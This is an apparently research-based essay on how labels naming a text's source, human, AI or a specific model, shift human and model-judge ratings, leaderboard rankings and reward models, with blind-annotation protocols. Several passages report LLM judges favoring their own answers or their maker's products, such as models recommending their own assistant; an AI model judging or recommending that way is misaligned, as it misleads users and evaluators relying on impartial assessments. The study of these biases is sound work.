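In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023), 310 people talked for about 30 minutes with a mental health support chatbot after reading a description of it as caring, as having no motives, or as manipulative. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3 and half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those who read the caring description believed it, compared with 79% for the neutral description and 44% for the manipulative one. People in the caring group rated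 the chatbot as more effective. The effects were larger for GPT-3 than for ELIZA.

The description also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote more positively, and it answered more positively, while conversations with people who believed it was manipulative became more negative over time. Unlike people in an experiment with labeled paragraphs, these participants were not rating identical text, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect a real difference in what the chatbot wrote.

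Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, attached electrodes to 64 people and told them that an AI system would adjust the pace of a letter-recognition task to their stress. The study used no AI. Some participants read that the system improved performance, and others read that it made performance worse. Every participant did the task once with the supposed AI "active" and once with it "inactive".

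On average, participants estimated that they would get, or had got, about 142 of 200 answers right with the AI and about 130 without it. They actually performed only slightly better when they believed the system was on, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% of answers right instead of 89.4%. Practice made a larger difference, since responses were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the task than in the first.

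Kloft and colleagues report that the negative description did not lower expectations, but the evidence for this is weak. Their estimates imply that people who read it judged the AI's benefit about 0.46 points lower on a seven-point scale, with a 95% range from 1.00 lower to 0.06 higher. In an online follow-up, 90 people stayed mildly optimistic after reading the negative description, but since everyone read it, the result doesn't show that the description made no difference. When participants had to show they understood the description, their optimism fell.

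Later work confirms that descriptions change people's impressions, but not that people disregard negative descriptions. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, the unflattering pages had a larger effect on perceived intelligence than the flattering ones. The type of description may explain this, since participants may find a low score beside two better models easier to believe than a claim that researchers built an AI to make them worse at a task.

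### Rival names on identical answers

To test whether a model's name changes ratings, researchers could show people the same answer, credit it to GPT for some and to Claude or Gemini for others, and compare the ratings. Few, if any, published experiments seem to have done this with human raters and the names of real competing models. A blind comparison of two models, or of successive versions of ChatGPT, shows only which answers people prefer without names. To measure the effect of the names, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with the names visible, and ideally with the names swapped.

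The human experiment closest to this question used invented chatbot names. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) recruited a sample of Americans that matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity, and analyzed data from 403 of them. Participants read an introduction to a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one, then debated it for three rounds about government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Both chatbots were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view.

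Before the conversation, people had less confidence in the Chinese chatbot's honesty and good intentions, but not in its competence. The conversation then changed people's minds substantially, and by about the same amount under both names. Participants did not argue more with the Chinese chatbot or concede less to it. Tests of whether the two groups were practically equal mostly supported this conclusion. The experiment shows more clearly than most of the persuasion experiments that a label can lower trust without lowering influence.

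We can learn little about brands from these names, however, because nobody had used DiscoveryAI or ZhengheAI and participants could rely only on the country of origin. GPT, Claude and Gemini have reputations based on people's own use, news coverage and published rankings, so their names could be more or less influential than unfamiliar ones.

The evidence from human raters on real model names is indirect. Morabito and colleagues show that a name combined with capability scores can shift first impressions by about half a standard deviation, within one company's products. Liu and colleagues show that an unfamiliar name and nationality can lower trust. Neither study measures how many votes a well-known model would gain on a page that displays its name, and it would be a mistake to estimate this from the 13.7-point or 33-point shifts that the labels "human" and "AI" produced in other experiments.

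### Model judges and the names of models

Language models used as judges provide far more data. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) already listed "compassion-fade bias", in which a model's judgment changes when the names of the models it is judging are hidden.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to write a blog post of about 200 words on each of ten titles. The same three models then picked the best post for each title when the posts had no model names, the true names, and two different arrangements of false names. The table shows how often each model picked its own post.

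| Judge and author | No name | Named "Claude" | Named "ChatGPT" | Named "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 18.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | not stated | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 51.4% | not stated | 11.3% |

When no names were shown, all three judges picked their own posts more often than the 33.3% expected from choosing at random among three posts. When the true names were added, the judges picked Claude's posts more often and Gemini's much less often, even when Gemini was the judge. Gemini picked its own posts 11.3% of the time when they carried its own name and 51.4% of the time when they carried Claude's.

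Saraf and colleagues report shifts of up to 50 percentage points in these choices, but the largest change in the table is 41.5 points, when Claude's posts were labeled as Gemini's instead of Claude's. Scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness changed by 12 points at most, as we would expect if a slight preference based on the label decided many close choices.

The researchers report no significance tests for these numbers. Under true names, ChatGPT's support for Gemini's posts was 1.34%, and percentages like that can't come from one vote on each of ten titles. The judges must have voted many times on the same posts, and those votes aren't independent. The researchers also exchanged all three names at once. When Claude's posts carried Gemini's name, ChatGPT's posts carried Claude's, so Claude's posts may have lost votes because of their own new name and because of a rival's.

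A medical study from September 2026 seems to point the other way. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight newer models answer clinical questions that American physicians had submitted, then rank all eight answers to each question. For 200 of the questions, the judges ranked the same answers both with and without the names of the models that wrote them. The researchers measured self-preference as

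answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

If the other judges put an answer in fourth place on average and the model that wrote it put it third, the bias is +1. The average bias was +1.24 places without names and +1.15 with them. The reduction of 0.094 places (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148) is small but unlikely to be due to chance. After correction for multiple tests, the reduction was clear for only one individual judge, Claude Opus 5.

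Seeing the names therefore did not increase these judges' preference for their own answers. Most of that preference was present when the names were hidden, perhaps because models tend to give higher ratings to answers written in their own style.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Ansari and colleagues' measure can't detect a name effect that all judges share. Suppose the name "Claude Opus 5" moves an answer up one place in every judge's ranking. The average rank from the other judges and the rank from Claude's own judge both improve by one, so the difference between them stays the same. Much of the effect in Saraf and colleagues' study was shared in this way. Under true names, all three judges gave Claude's posts between 54% and 60% of their votes and Gemini's posts 11% or less. If judges agree more on which names are good, answer rank bias could fall slightly, as it did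 in the medical study. The studies also differ in their models, texts and questions, so this is only one possible explanation.

The type of judgment matters as well. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each statement appeared once with no source and once with each of nine sources, including named models and people from particular countries, for 192,000 ratings in all. Model names mostly had small effects. Three of the four models agreed slightly less with statements when told they had written them.

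Nationality mattered much more than model names. Crediting a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. For DeepSeek's model, agreement dropped 6.2 points across all topics and 24.4 points for international politics. In one case, its agreement with a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was credited to "a person" and 0% when it was credited to "a person from China", with the explanation that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. The small effects of model names may partly be a ceiling effect, since the judges already agreed with most statements more than 90% of the time.

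A judge's explanations are a poor way to detect the influence of source labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that model judges favored sources in the order expert, human, language model and unknown, but almost never mentioned the source when justifying a verdict. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed GPT-4o's choices by 18 points.

Unlike people, model judges can also be biased toward names linked to themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models either their true identity or that they were a competitor. In all 12 versions of the test, Gemini gave relatively better ratings to candidates and technologies linked to Gemini when told its true identity. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, compared with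 15% for other companies' models. But self-preference doesn't explain every result, because Gemini 2.5 Flash marked down its own name in the blog experiment, and the Anthropic judge in *Same Text, Different Filename* favored texts credited to a rival.

Model judges are therefore a poor substitute for the missing human experiment. Their preferences for names differ between companies and versions, and the same model may react differently to a blog post and a medical answer. However, *Label Effects* (2026) found that people and models both rely on labels that credit a text to a human or to AI. Eye tracking showed that people relied on them heavily, and models judging the same kind of material gave the label more weight than the content. The paper cautiously suggests that models may pick up this reliance when developers train them to match human preferences.

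## What labels do to preference data and model rankings

Nobody seems to have measured how many votes a well-known model gains when people can see its name. Even without that number, we can work out what such an effect would do to a ranking by adding it to the Bradley–Terry formula. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of models A and B as raters would judge them from the answers alone. Let s_A and s_B be the pull of their names, meaning how much a visible name adds to a model's apparent strength. Then

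P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(a + s_A) − (b + s_B)]))

In a blind vote both pulls are zero, so the formula reduces to the ordinary one. A pull can also be negative. In the formula, each pull is the same for every question and rater. This is a simplification, since label effects vary a great deal with the task.

### When the pull cancels

Regrouping the terms in square brackets gives (a − b) + (s_A − s_B), so the names affect a vote only through the difference between their pulls. If both names help their models equally, the pulls cancel and named votes rank the models as blind votes would. Names also can't distort comparisons between answers from the same model, such as those a developer collects from annotators when training it.

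The effects of the two labels on ratings don't cancel when the labels differ and raters care about the difference. For example, one company may have a better reputation, or a familiar product may be compared with a model few raters have heard of.

The distortion can also reach models whose names nobody saw, because the Bradley–Terry method estimates all models' strengths together. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and each pair receives the same number of votes. Voters see the names when comparing A with B, and A wins 60% of those votes because of its name. All votes involving C are blind and split evenly. The best-fitting strengths then put A about 23 Elo points above C and B about 23 points below it.

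### Why named votes alone can't reveal the pull

If every answer carries its model's name, we can estimate the sum a + s from the votes, but not how much of it comes from the answers and how much from the name. If A wins 60% of the votes against B when names are shown, it leads by about 70 Elo points. The table gives three possible explanations for this lead.

| Explanation | A's lead on answers alone | Advantage of A's name | Lead in named votes |
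|---|---|---|---|
| Names make no difference | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| The models are equally good | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| A is the weaker model | −30 | 100 | 70 |

All three predict the same votes, so we can't tell from the votes which is correct. In general, we can add any number to a model's strength and subtract it from the effect of its name without changing any predicted result.

The ordinary formula also doesn't fully determine the models' strengths, but this is harmless because adding the same number to every strength changes neither the predicted win rates nor the ranking. Chiang and colleagues settle the values by setting one model's strength to zero. When raters see the models' names, a separate value is undetermined for each model, and choosing those values by convention would decide the ranking.

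Collecting more named votes only measures a + s more precisely. Chiang and colleagues calculate margins of error with a method that is valid for large samples even when the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe the votes exactly. With named votes, the method would give valid margins of error around a + s, which is the wrong quantity. They also describe a check for suspicious voters that compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models. That might catch one fan of a company, but not a preference for its name that most voters share.

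Separating the two parts takes votes on the same kinds of answers with different labels or none. If raters and questions are alike in both sets of votes, then

s_A − s_B = (A's lead in named votes) − (A's lead in blind votes)

### The literary-style experiment in Elo points

Haverals and Martin had people compare GPT-4's versions of a story with Queneau's. The table converts the vote percentages into Elo points.

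| Votes | Chose the AI text | Odds | AI text's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 55.3% | 1.24 | +37 |
| True labels | 47.8% | 0.92 | −15 |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 1.60 | +81 |
| Blind and true labels, pooled equally | 51.6% | 1.06 | +11 |

True labels moved the AI text from 37 points ahead to 15 points behind. In the formula, this means the GPT-4 label's pull was 52 points lower than the Queneau label's.

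The swapped labels provide a check. If D is the AI text's lead on the text alone and L is the pull of its label relative to the human one, then D + L = −15 with true labels and D − L = 81 with swapped labels. Solving the two equations gives

D = (−15 + 81) / 2 = 33

L = (−15 − 81) / 2 = −48

The labeled votes alone therefore predict a blind lead of 33 points, close to the 37 that Haverals and Martin observed. The difference is well within the margin of error, so treating the label as a fixed amount added to a text's strength works reasonably well, at least on average over the 30 styles.

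Pooling the blind and true-label votes equally gives a lead of about 11 points, which describes neither group. If a share *q* of the pooled votes has true labels, then

AI text's lead ≈ 37 − 52 × *q*

The lead disappears when about 70% of the votes are labeled. A ranking based on such a pool could therefore change with the proportion of labeled votes, even if the texts and the raters' tastes stayed the same.

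This estimate is calculated from one study comparing human and AI text, not measured on a model leaderboard. Leaderboards compare AI systems with each other, and the difference between two companies' names in their effect on ratings could be much smaller than 52 points, or larger.

Even a small bias from knowing a model's name could change its rank, because many models on a leaderboard have similar scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes two versions of the model Aya-Vision-32B that scored 1097 and 1059 on Arena, with nine other models between them. Two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052, with four models between them, so chance alone can move a model several places. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of chance but does not remove the bias from a name.

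### What a reward model would learn from named votes

An analyst who knows which votes were cast with model names visible can leave them out of a ranking. The influence of names is harder to spot in a reward model, whose input is a prompt and a response without the author's name. If names influenced the votes used for training, the reward model can reproduce that influence only through text features associated with a name, such as a model's usual headings, opening phrases or response length.

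Suppose the training votes compare answers from A and B with their names visible. To a rough approximation, the reward model would learn

score ≈ quality of the text + (chance that A wrote it) × s_A + (chance that B wrote it) × s_B

where the chances are those that someone could infer from the text alone. Say A's name is worth 50 Elo points and B's is worth nothing. A text that is 90% likely to be A's, judging by its style, gets 45 extra points, and a text that is 20% likely to be A's gets 10. The text in A's style therefore has a 35-point advantage that has nothing to do with its quality. If A and B wrote indistinguishably, every text would get the same 25 points and the pull would cancel.

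Training a new model on these scores would push it toward A's style, even though raters had rewarded A's name. The new model wouldn't have that name, so its users might have no reason to prefer the style.

This argument is an inference, and nobody seems to have published a direct test of it. The direct test would be to train one reward model on votes cast with model names visible and another on blind votes for the same answers, then compare how they score unlabeled text. Researchers have, however, examined parts of the argument.

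The medical study by Ansari and colleagues suggests that style often reveals which model wrote a text, at least to other models. The AI judges favored their own answers almost as strongly when the names were hidden as when they were shown. The researchers think the judges were responding to style, formatting or ways of reasoning, which a reward model would also see.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns that standard reward models can become highly sensitive to features such as length and formatting, which may accompany good answers in the training data without making them good. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, a benchmark on which many reward models did little better than guessing in the hardest setting that controlled for style.

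*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found evidence against this. The reward models' preferences persisted after a language model reworded every response while keeping its meaning. But the benchmark tests whether a response meets a particular user's requirements, and rewording doesn't change that. A name would influence preferences most when two answers are about equally good, which the benchmark doesn't test.

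**Whether reward models favor the style of particular models.** Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, come closest to testing this. They took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, written by 24 language models, and scored them with five reward models. Then they used ten other language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to measure how typical each answer was of each model:

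style score for model *m* = log-likelihood per byte under *m* − median log-likelihood per byte under the other nine

For example, an answer has a high style score for a Qwen model if that model would have been much more likely to write it than the other models. Fein and colleagues correlated these scores with the rewards. The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, and correlations for individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Squaring these values suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward on average and 4–16% in the strongest cases.

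All five reward models showed the pattern, but it is weak evidence for the argument about names. With 4,800 answers, even a correlation of 0.03 would be statistically significant. Fein and colleagues also didn't hold quality constant, so an answer typical of a good model may get a higher reward because it is better. Nor can their data show where a preference for a style came from. It could arise without any visible names, for instance because a reward model starts from a language model and inherits its biases toward certain styles. They could not test OpenAI's or Anthropic's styles, because the method needs probabilities that those companies don't release.

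If a reward model learned raters' bias for or against a model's name, the bias would be hard to remove. Fein and colleagues reduced simpler biases by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activations that represents a feature, such as length, and subtracting it. In an older reward model, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. They expect no such simple fix for a bias toward a model's style, because style is entangled with content and varies with the prompt. Crude corrections can also overshoot. Several newer reward models, trained on data selected to reduce the preference for long answers, penalize long correct ones.

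Haverals and Martin suggest that language models got their bias against AI-labeled text partly from preference training. But by the argument above, if the names were on the raters' screens and not in the training text, the reward model could learn only a preference for certain ways of writing, not a reaction to the word "AI".

### Where named votes come from

Named judgments come from comparison sites, chatbot products and public collections of chats. The table shows what raters can see in each case and what the resulting records contain.

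| Source | What raters can see | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, battle mode | No names until after the vote | Votes used for the public ranking |
| Arena, Side by Side | Names of two models they chose | Votes kept for research |
| Arena, Direct | Name of one model they chose | Chats without votes |
| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | Names in two of three modes | Chats without votes or a note of the mode |
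| Ratings inside a chatbot product | The product's name, and often the model's | Ratings of one answer at a time |
| Votes on Reddit or Stack Exchange | The writer's username | Votes on posts, mostly by people |

Arena leaves "Side by Side" votes out of its public ranking, but LMArena states that it may publish the prompts and votes it collects in this mode. Anyone who trains on a published set would therefore need to check whether it has a field that marks the mode.

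LMArena also shares some user feedback with companies to help them build better models, according to its page *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress*. The page describes battle mode and doesn't mention votes cast when model names are visible. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, companies whose models are hosted by other firms may ask for 20% of the data involving their models, including the votes.

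Training on such data can change a model substantially. The same paper reports that raising the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. The experiment didn't compare named with blind data, but it suggests that quirks in the data could carry over to the trained model.

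*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August 2023. Users could chat with a single model, two anonymous models, or two models they had picked. Each record has an identifier, the model's name, the text, the language and the output of a moderation tool. The paper lists no field for which kind of chat it was, so someone who downloads the data can't tell whether a user knew which model was answering.

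Zheng and colleagues state that the collection contains no preference annotations, although Fein and colleagues mention it among widely used preference datasets. It therefore has no votes for a label to bias. Labels could still affect estimates of user satisfaction inferred from the conversations, such as counts of how often users complain or thank the model, because those reactions may depend on what users expected of a named model.

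Zheng and colleagues used their own vote data to select 39,000 conversations with open models, then fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 on them. They don't specify whether the voters could see the models' names. The resulting model scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, compared with 6.03 for one trained on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They blame the quality of the open models' answers, and the smaller amount of training text may also have contributed. Neither explanation involves names, but the case shows that votes can end up in training data even when it is unclear whether the voters saw which model they were rating.

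Someone who clicks a thumbs-up in a chatbot app knows whose app it is. If all the ratings are for one model under one name, that knowledge should affect every answer's rating equally, so the effect cancels when the developer compares answers. The effect may not cancel when the developer compares a new version with its predecessor or pools ratings of both, because the announcement of the new version can change what users expect. This concern is realistic, since a description of a model changed people's first impressions of it in an experiment by Morabito and colleagues.

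**Votes on discussion sites.** Zheng and colleagues also mention preference datasets built from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Voters there can usually see the writer's username and, on Stack Exchange, a reputation score. These labels identify a person rather than a model. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to prefer the way well-known contributors write.

### Why comparing named with blind votes isn't enough

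Arena collects both kinds of votes, so it may seem that we could subtract one from the other to find the pull of each name. The subtraction works only if the same kinds of people ask the same kinds of questions in both modes. Otherwise

difference between named and blind leads = difference in pull + effect of different users and prompts

The choice of prompts can have a large effect on how often one model beats another. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate Arena prompts from 1 to 10 on how well they would test a model's problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. They then looked at users' votes between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 prompts rated above 8 and 50 rated below 2. GPT-4 won 52% of the time on the high-rated prompts and 22% on the low-rated ones, where many of the votes were presumably ties.

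Suppose half of the prompts in blind votes are demanding and half are trivial, while in named votes 80% are demanding because people who pick their own models tend to test them harder. GPT-4's win rate would be

blind: 0.5 × 52 + 0.5 × 22 = 37%

named: 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 22 = 46%

GPT-4 would gain nine points from the prompts alone, more than the 7.5 points its texts lost under true labels in the literary-style experiment. An analyst who ignored the prompts would attribute the gain to GPT-4's name. The 80% is invented, and with 50 prompts in each group, each win rate is uncertain by more than 10 points, but such a shift is plausible.

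Some evidence suggests that people ask different models for different things. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, the moderation tool flagged a user's message as potentially harmful in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B and 3% of those with Llama-2-13B-chat. Each model had about 30,000 conversations. The figures include duplicates, and users may have made more harmful requests after a model complied. But random assignment of models to users would be unlikely to produce such a gap alone, and many of these users had chosen their model.

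The users may differ as well. Zheng and colleagues warn that most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Those who choose two models by name may know even more about the models' reputations, or have a favorite they want to win.

Battle mode and "Side by Side" also differ in who chooses the models. In battle mode, the site does, and Arena (2026) says that publicly available models typically have an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments. Because the site chooses the pairs, Chiang and colleagues can weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair would be chosen, which stops frequent pairings from dominating the ranking. In "Side by Side", users choose the pair for reasons that nobody records, so no such probability is available.

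An analyst could reduce these problems by matching named and blind votes on the pair of models, the language and the type of question, or by looking only at users who voted in both modes. Differences that the data don't capture would remain, such as a user choosing a question because they expect a particular model to answer it well. The analyst could attribute a difference in votes to the names only if the site decided at random who sees them.

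## Blind annotation: what to hide, what still shows, when to disclose

The simplest way to keep a source's name from influencing ratings is to hide it from raters while they vote. They can still learn or guess the source in several other ways, and a good protocol prevents as many of these as possible.

### A blind protocol, step by step

The first step is to replace each model's name with a neutral label. Chen and colleagues describe Arena's battle mode, which labels the two answers "Model A" and "Model B". The labels must also not stay with the same models. If "Model A" were the same system for twenty questions in a row, a rater would form an opinion of it and judge its next answer partly on that opinion. Arena avoids this by drawing new models after every vote, even within the same chat. Companies can also test unreleased models there, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*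 (2026) requires a separate anonymous label for each.

Next, the researcher randomizes which answer appears on the left. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that votes in one of the site's newer formats favored the left-hand answer. If the left answer won 52% of votes between two equally good answers, a model that always appeared there would gain about 14 Elo points. Randomizing the position removes this advantage on average. When language models are the judges, researchers can show each pair in both orders. Mahbub and Feng (2026) did this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* and threw out verdicts that changed with the order. Human raters would remember the first showing, so it is better to vary the order between people.

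Answers may contain the names that the page hides. Researchers who prepare their material in advance can cut such phrases before anyone reads the texts, but a live site can only discard votes afterwards. Arena originally used a keyword filter, described by Chiang and colleagues in 2024, that removed conversations containing names such as "GPT", "Claude", "OpenAI" or "Anthropic". Such a filter also discards harmless questions about OpenAI's history, and it misses answers in which a model describes its maker without naming it.

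In July 2025 Arena strengthened this step. A language model now labels a conversation as an identity leak if the visitor directly tried to find out which model was answering, for instance by asking "What is your name?" Arena discards these conversations and others associated with them. The label applies to fewer than 4% of all votes. In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently, as part of an overhaul that barely changed the rankings.

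The published rule therefore depends on what the visitor asked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* instead describes it as discarding votes in which a model revealed its identity, but a model might do that without being asked. It is unclear from the changelog whether such votes count. Filtering by question has a statistical advantage. Arena picks the models, so a visitor's first question can't depend on which models will answer it, and discarding votes because of that question affects all models alike. Filtering by answer would discard more votes involving models that often name themselves.

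The remaining leaks probably distort the ranking only a little. Even if showing a model's name added 100 Elo points to its score, leaks in 4% of its votes would add only about four. Leaks would matter more if they were concentrated on a few models.

Researchers can also leave AI out of the instructions, as Haverals and Martin did in their blind condition, which makes raters less likely to look for it. This withholds information without stating anything false, and an ethics board may accept it if the texts are harmless and the researchers explain the study afterwards. The omission is harder to justify when people are asking for advice about their own illness, and it is impossible on Arena, whose visitors come to compare AI models. Researchers who want to know what raters guessed about the texts' origin should ask only after the last rating, because the question suggests that some of the texts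 may come from AI.

Finally, raters learn the models' names only after voting, if at all. Arena shows the names immediately after the vote and does not count any vote cast once they are visible. On its first video leaderboards, several people could vote on the same pair of videos and the names appeared after two votes, so Arena used only the votes cast before then. Showing the names probably gives visitors a reason to vote, but it may also teach regular voters to recognize each model's style. Researchers who pay their raters can wait until the end of the session to show the names.

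These steps blind the voters but not the companies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and argues that publishing only the best score inflates a company's rank. Arena replied that this selection bias disappears quickly. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that submits models to Arena.

### What still shows

Raters may recognize an author from the writing alone, though most people can't do this reliably. Dibia cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-generated self-descriptions correctly only 50–52% of the time, and another study in which training raised accuracy to about 55%. Both predate 2025, but later studies of ordinary readers and professionals mostly found similar results. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a 2025 study in which 63 university lecturers identified 57% of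 AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. It also covers small studies in which experienced coaches often failed to recognize AI training plans and spine surgeons could not pick out AI-written personal statements.

Lecturers, coaches and surgeons are experts in their subjects, but not necessarily in how chatbots write. People who use chatbots for writing seem to be much better at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to distinguish articles in American newspapers and magazines from AI articles on the same topics. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro wrote the AI articles.

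| Readers (first batch of 60 articles) | AI articles correctly identified | Human articles mistaken for AI | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never used LLMs for writing | 56.7% | 51.7% | 4.03 |
| Five who often used LLMs for writing | 92.7% | 4.0% | 4.39 |

The five frequent users then read 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. Individually they were less reliable. One identified at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude but only 17% of those by o1-pro. Another, who had never used Claude, did worst on Claude's articles, which suggests that some people learn to recognize one company's models rather than AI writing in general. A sample of five shows that such readers exist but not how common they are. Researchers can't find them by asking people how sure they are, because the readers who were practically guessing were almost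 as confident.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose raters act on a guess exactly as they would act on a label, and a share *q* of their guesses are correct. Compared with raters who have no idea of the source, the AI text then loses

(2*q* − 1) × half the gap between the swapped-label and open-label results

In Haverals and Martin's style experiment, half the gap is about 6.9 points. Raters who guess the source correctly 52% of the time, like those who rarely used LLMs for writing, would lower the AI text's vote share by about 0.3 points. Raters who are right 94% of the time would lower it by about 6 points, almost as much as if they saw the true label. The real drop is probably smaller, because people trust a guess less than a label and people who use AI every day may mind it less. But a lab that recruits heavy chatbot users to compare human and AI writing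 shouldn't assume that removing the labels blinds them.

On Arena, voters would have to recognize which model wrote an answer, not just that a model did. Software can often identify the source of a text from the text alone. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that current models recognize AI prose about as well as commercial detectors, and Mahbub and Feng report that model judges can pick out their own answers.

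In the explanations Russell and colleagues collected from frequent users, the most common clues were overused words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", followed closely by formulaic structure, including vague, optimistic conclusions. Chat answers offer other clues, such as headings, bulleted lists and a typical length. Refusals may be especially revealing, because different companies' models decline different requests and word their refusals differently.

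Arena corrects its scores for some of these features. In August 2024 LMArena reported that the ranking changed when it controlled for length and formatting. The correction adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(a − b) + β × (x_A − x_B)]))

Here x is a feature of each answer, such as its length, and β measures how much voters favor that feature. The correction can't distinguish voters who like long answers from voters who take a long answer as a sign of their favorite model, so it removes both effects. It doesn't remove the effects of features that nobody measured, such as word choice. The size of β depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction by default to its leaderboard for search tools, because style affected votes differently there.

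Rewriting answers to hide their style is only a partial solution, at least for model judges. When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge became less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. They then had the judge reword its rival's answer, so that both were in the judge's style, and its preference for its own wrong answers grew. With the differences in style gone, the judges seem to have favored the answer that matched their own conclusion. Heavy rewriting also means that raters no longer judge the text users would see.

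### Blind votes inside a named chat

A newer feature on Arena can let information about the source enter a vote through the conversation. According to Arena (2026), 10% of direct sessions, in which a visitor chats with a named model, are interrupted by a battle between two randomly drawn models. The visitor returns to the chat after voting, and Arena has counted these votes in its rankings since May 2026. These battles add many votes, with longer and harder prompts.

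The two competing models have no names on them, but the visitor knows which model wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena found that models from the same company as that earlier model had an advantage. It now estimates this advantage, along with the left-hand bias, as part of the ranking formula. In simplified form,

log odds that A wins = (a − b) + c × direct + d × same

where "direct" is 1 if the battle interrupted a direct chat and 0 otherwise, and "same" is 1 if only A comes from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 in other cases. The coefficient c is the advantage of appearing on the left in these battles, and d is the advantage of coming from the same company.

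The same-company advantage has at least three possible causes. Visitors may recognize a familiar style, they may have chosen a company whose writing they like, or a related model may continue the conversation better. The correction removes the effects of all three, although the last is arguably a merit of the answer. Arena can estimate the advantage because it draws the competing models at random, but the changelog doesn't give its size.

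### Unlabeled readers who suspect AI

Readers who suspect that AI wrote a text also tend to find more fault with it. Among the 863 critical Amazon reviews that Dibia analyzed, 4.4% raised the possibility of AI authorship. These reviews complained more than other critical reviews about shallow content (d = 0.90) and poor presentation (d = 0.78), and less about misleading titles or formatting (d = −0.66).

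These large differences don't show that suspicion made readers harsher. Readers may have formed a poor opinion first and then suspected AI, as with suspected AI help in the empathy studies. Dibia also collected these reviews because their ratings were low, so the analysis can't show whether suspicion lowers ratings.

Dibia distinguishes reviewers who used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about formulaic writing, without seriously claiming that a machine wrote the book, from those who gave evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or passages that looked like pasted chatbot replies. Raters' comments can be ambiguous in the same way, because "sounds like ChatGPT" may describe the style or identify the source. A separate question at the end, asking who the rater thinks wrote each text, resolves the ambiguity.

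Asking raters to guess which of two texts is AI-written shows whether the blinding worked. With 200 raters each making one guess, chance alone would usually produce between 43% and 57% correct answers, and a result well above that range would mean that the raters could tell. Researchers shouldn't drop everyone who guessed correctly, because raters may base their guesses on which text they preferred, and removing them would change the result for reasons unrelated to labels.

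Suspicion may do the most damage when people wrote some of the texts and AI wrote the others. Dibia cites research in which readers trusted AI writing less in such mixed settings.

### When hiding the source is the wrong choice

Blinding is a mistake when the source is part of what researchers want to measure, as when they ask whether a reply makes someone feel cared for. A blind rating of the reply measures only how well it is written.

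Blinding is also a mistake when the question is how people will respond to a product whose name they will always see. If a company is choosing a chatbot for its staff and employees distrust one brand, they may use it less however good its answers are, and a blind test would miss that. The effect of the name may not last, though. Morabito and colleagues found that the gap between users who were oversold on a system and users who were undersold narrowed within a single session, so a company that relies on first impressions of a name may choose the worse tool.

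A developer who collects votes to train a new model needs blind votes, because the new model won't have the name that influenced the voters. The same pair of answers can therefore require blind votes in one project and named votes in another.

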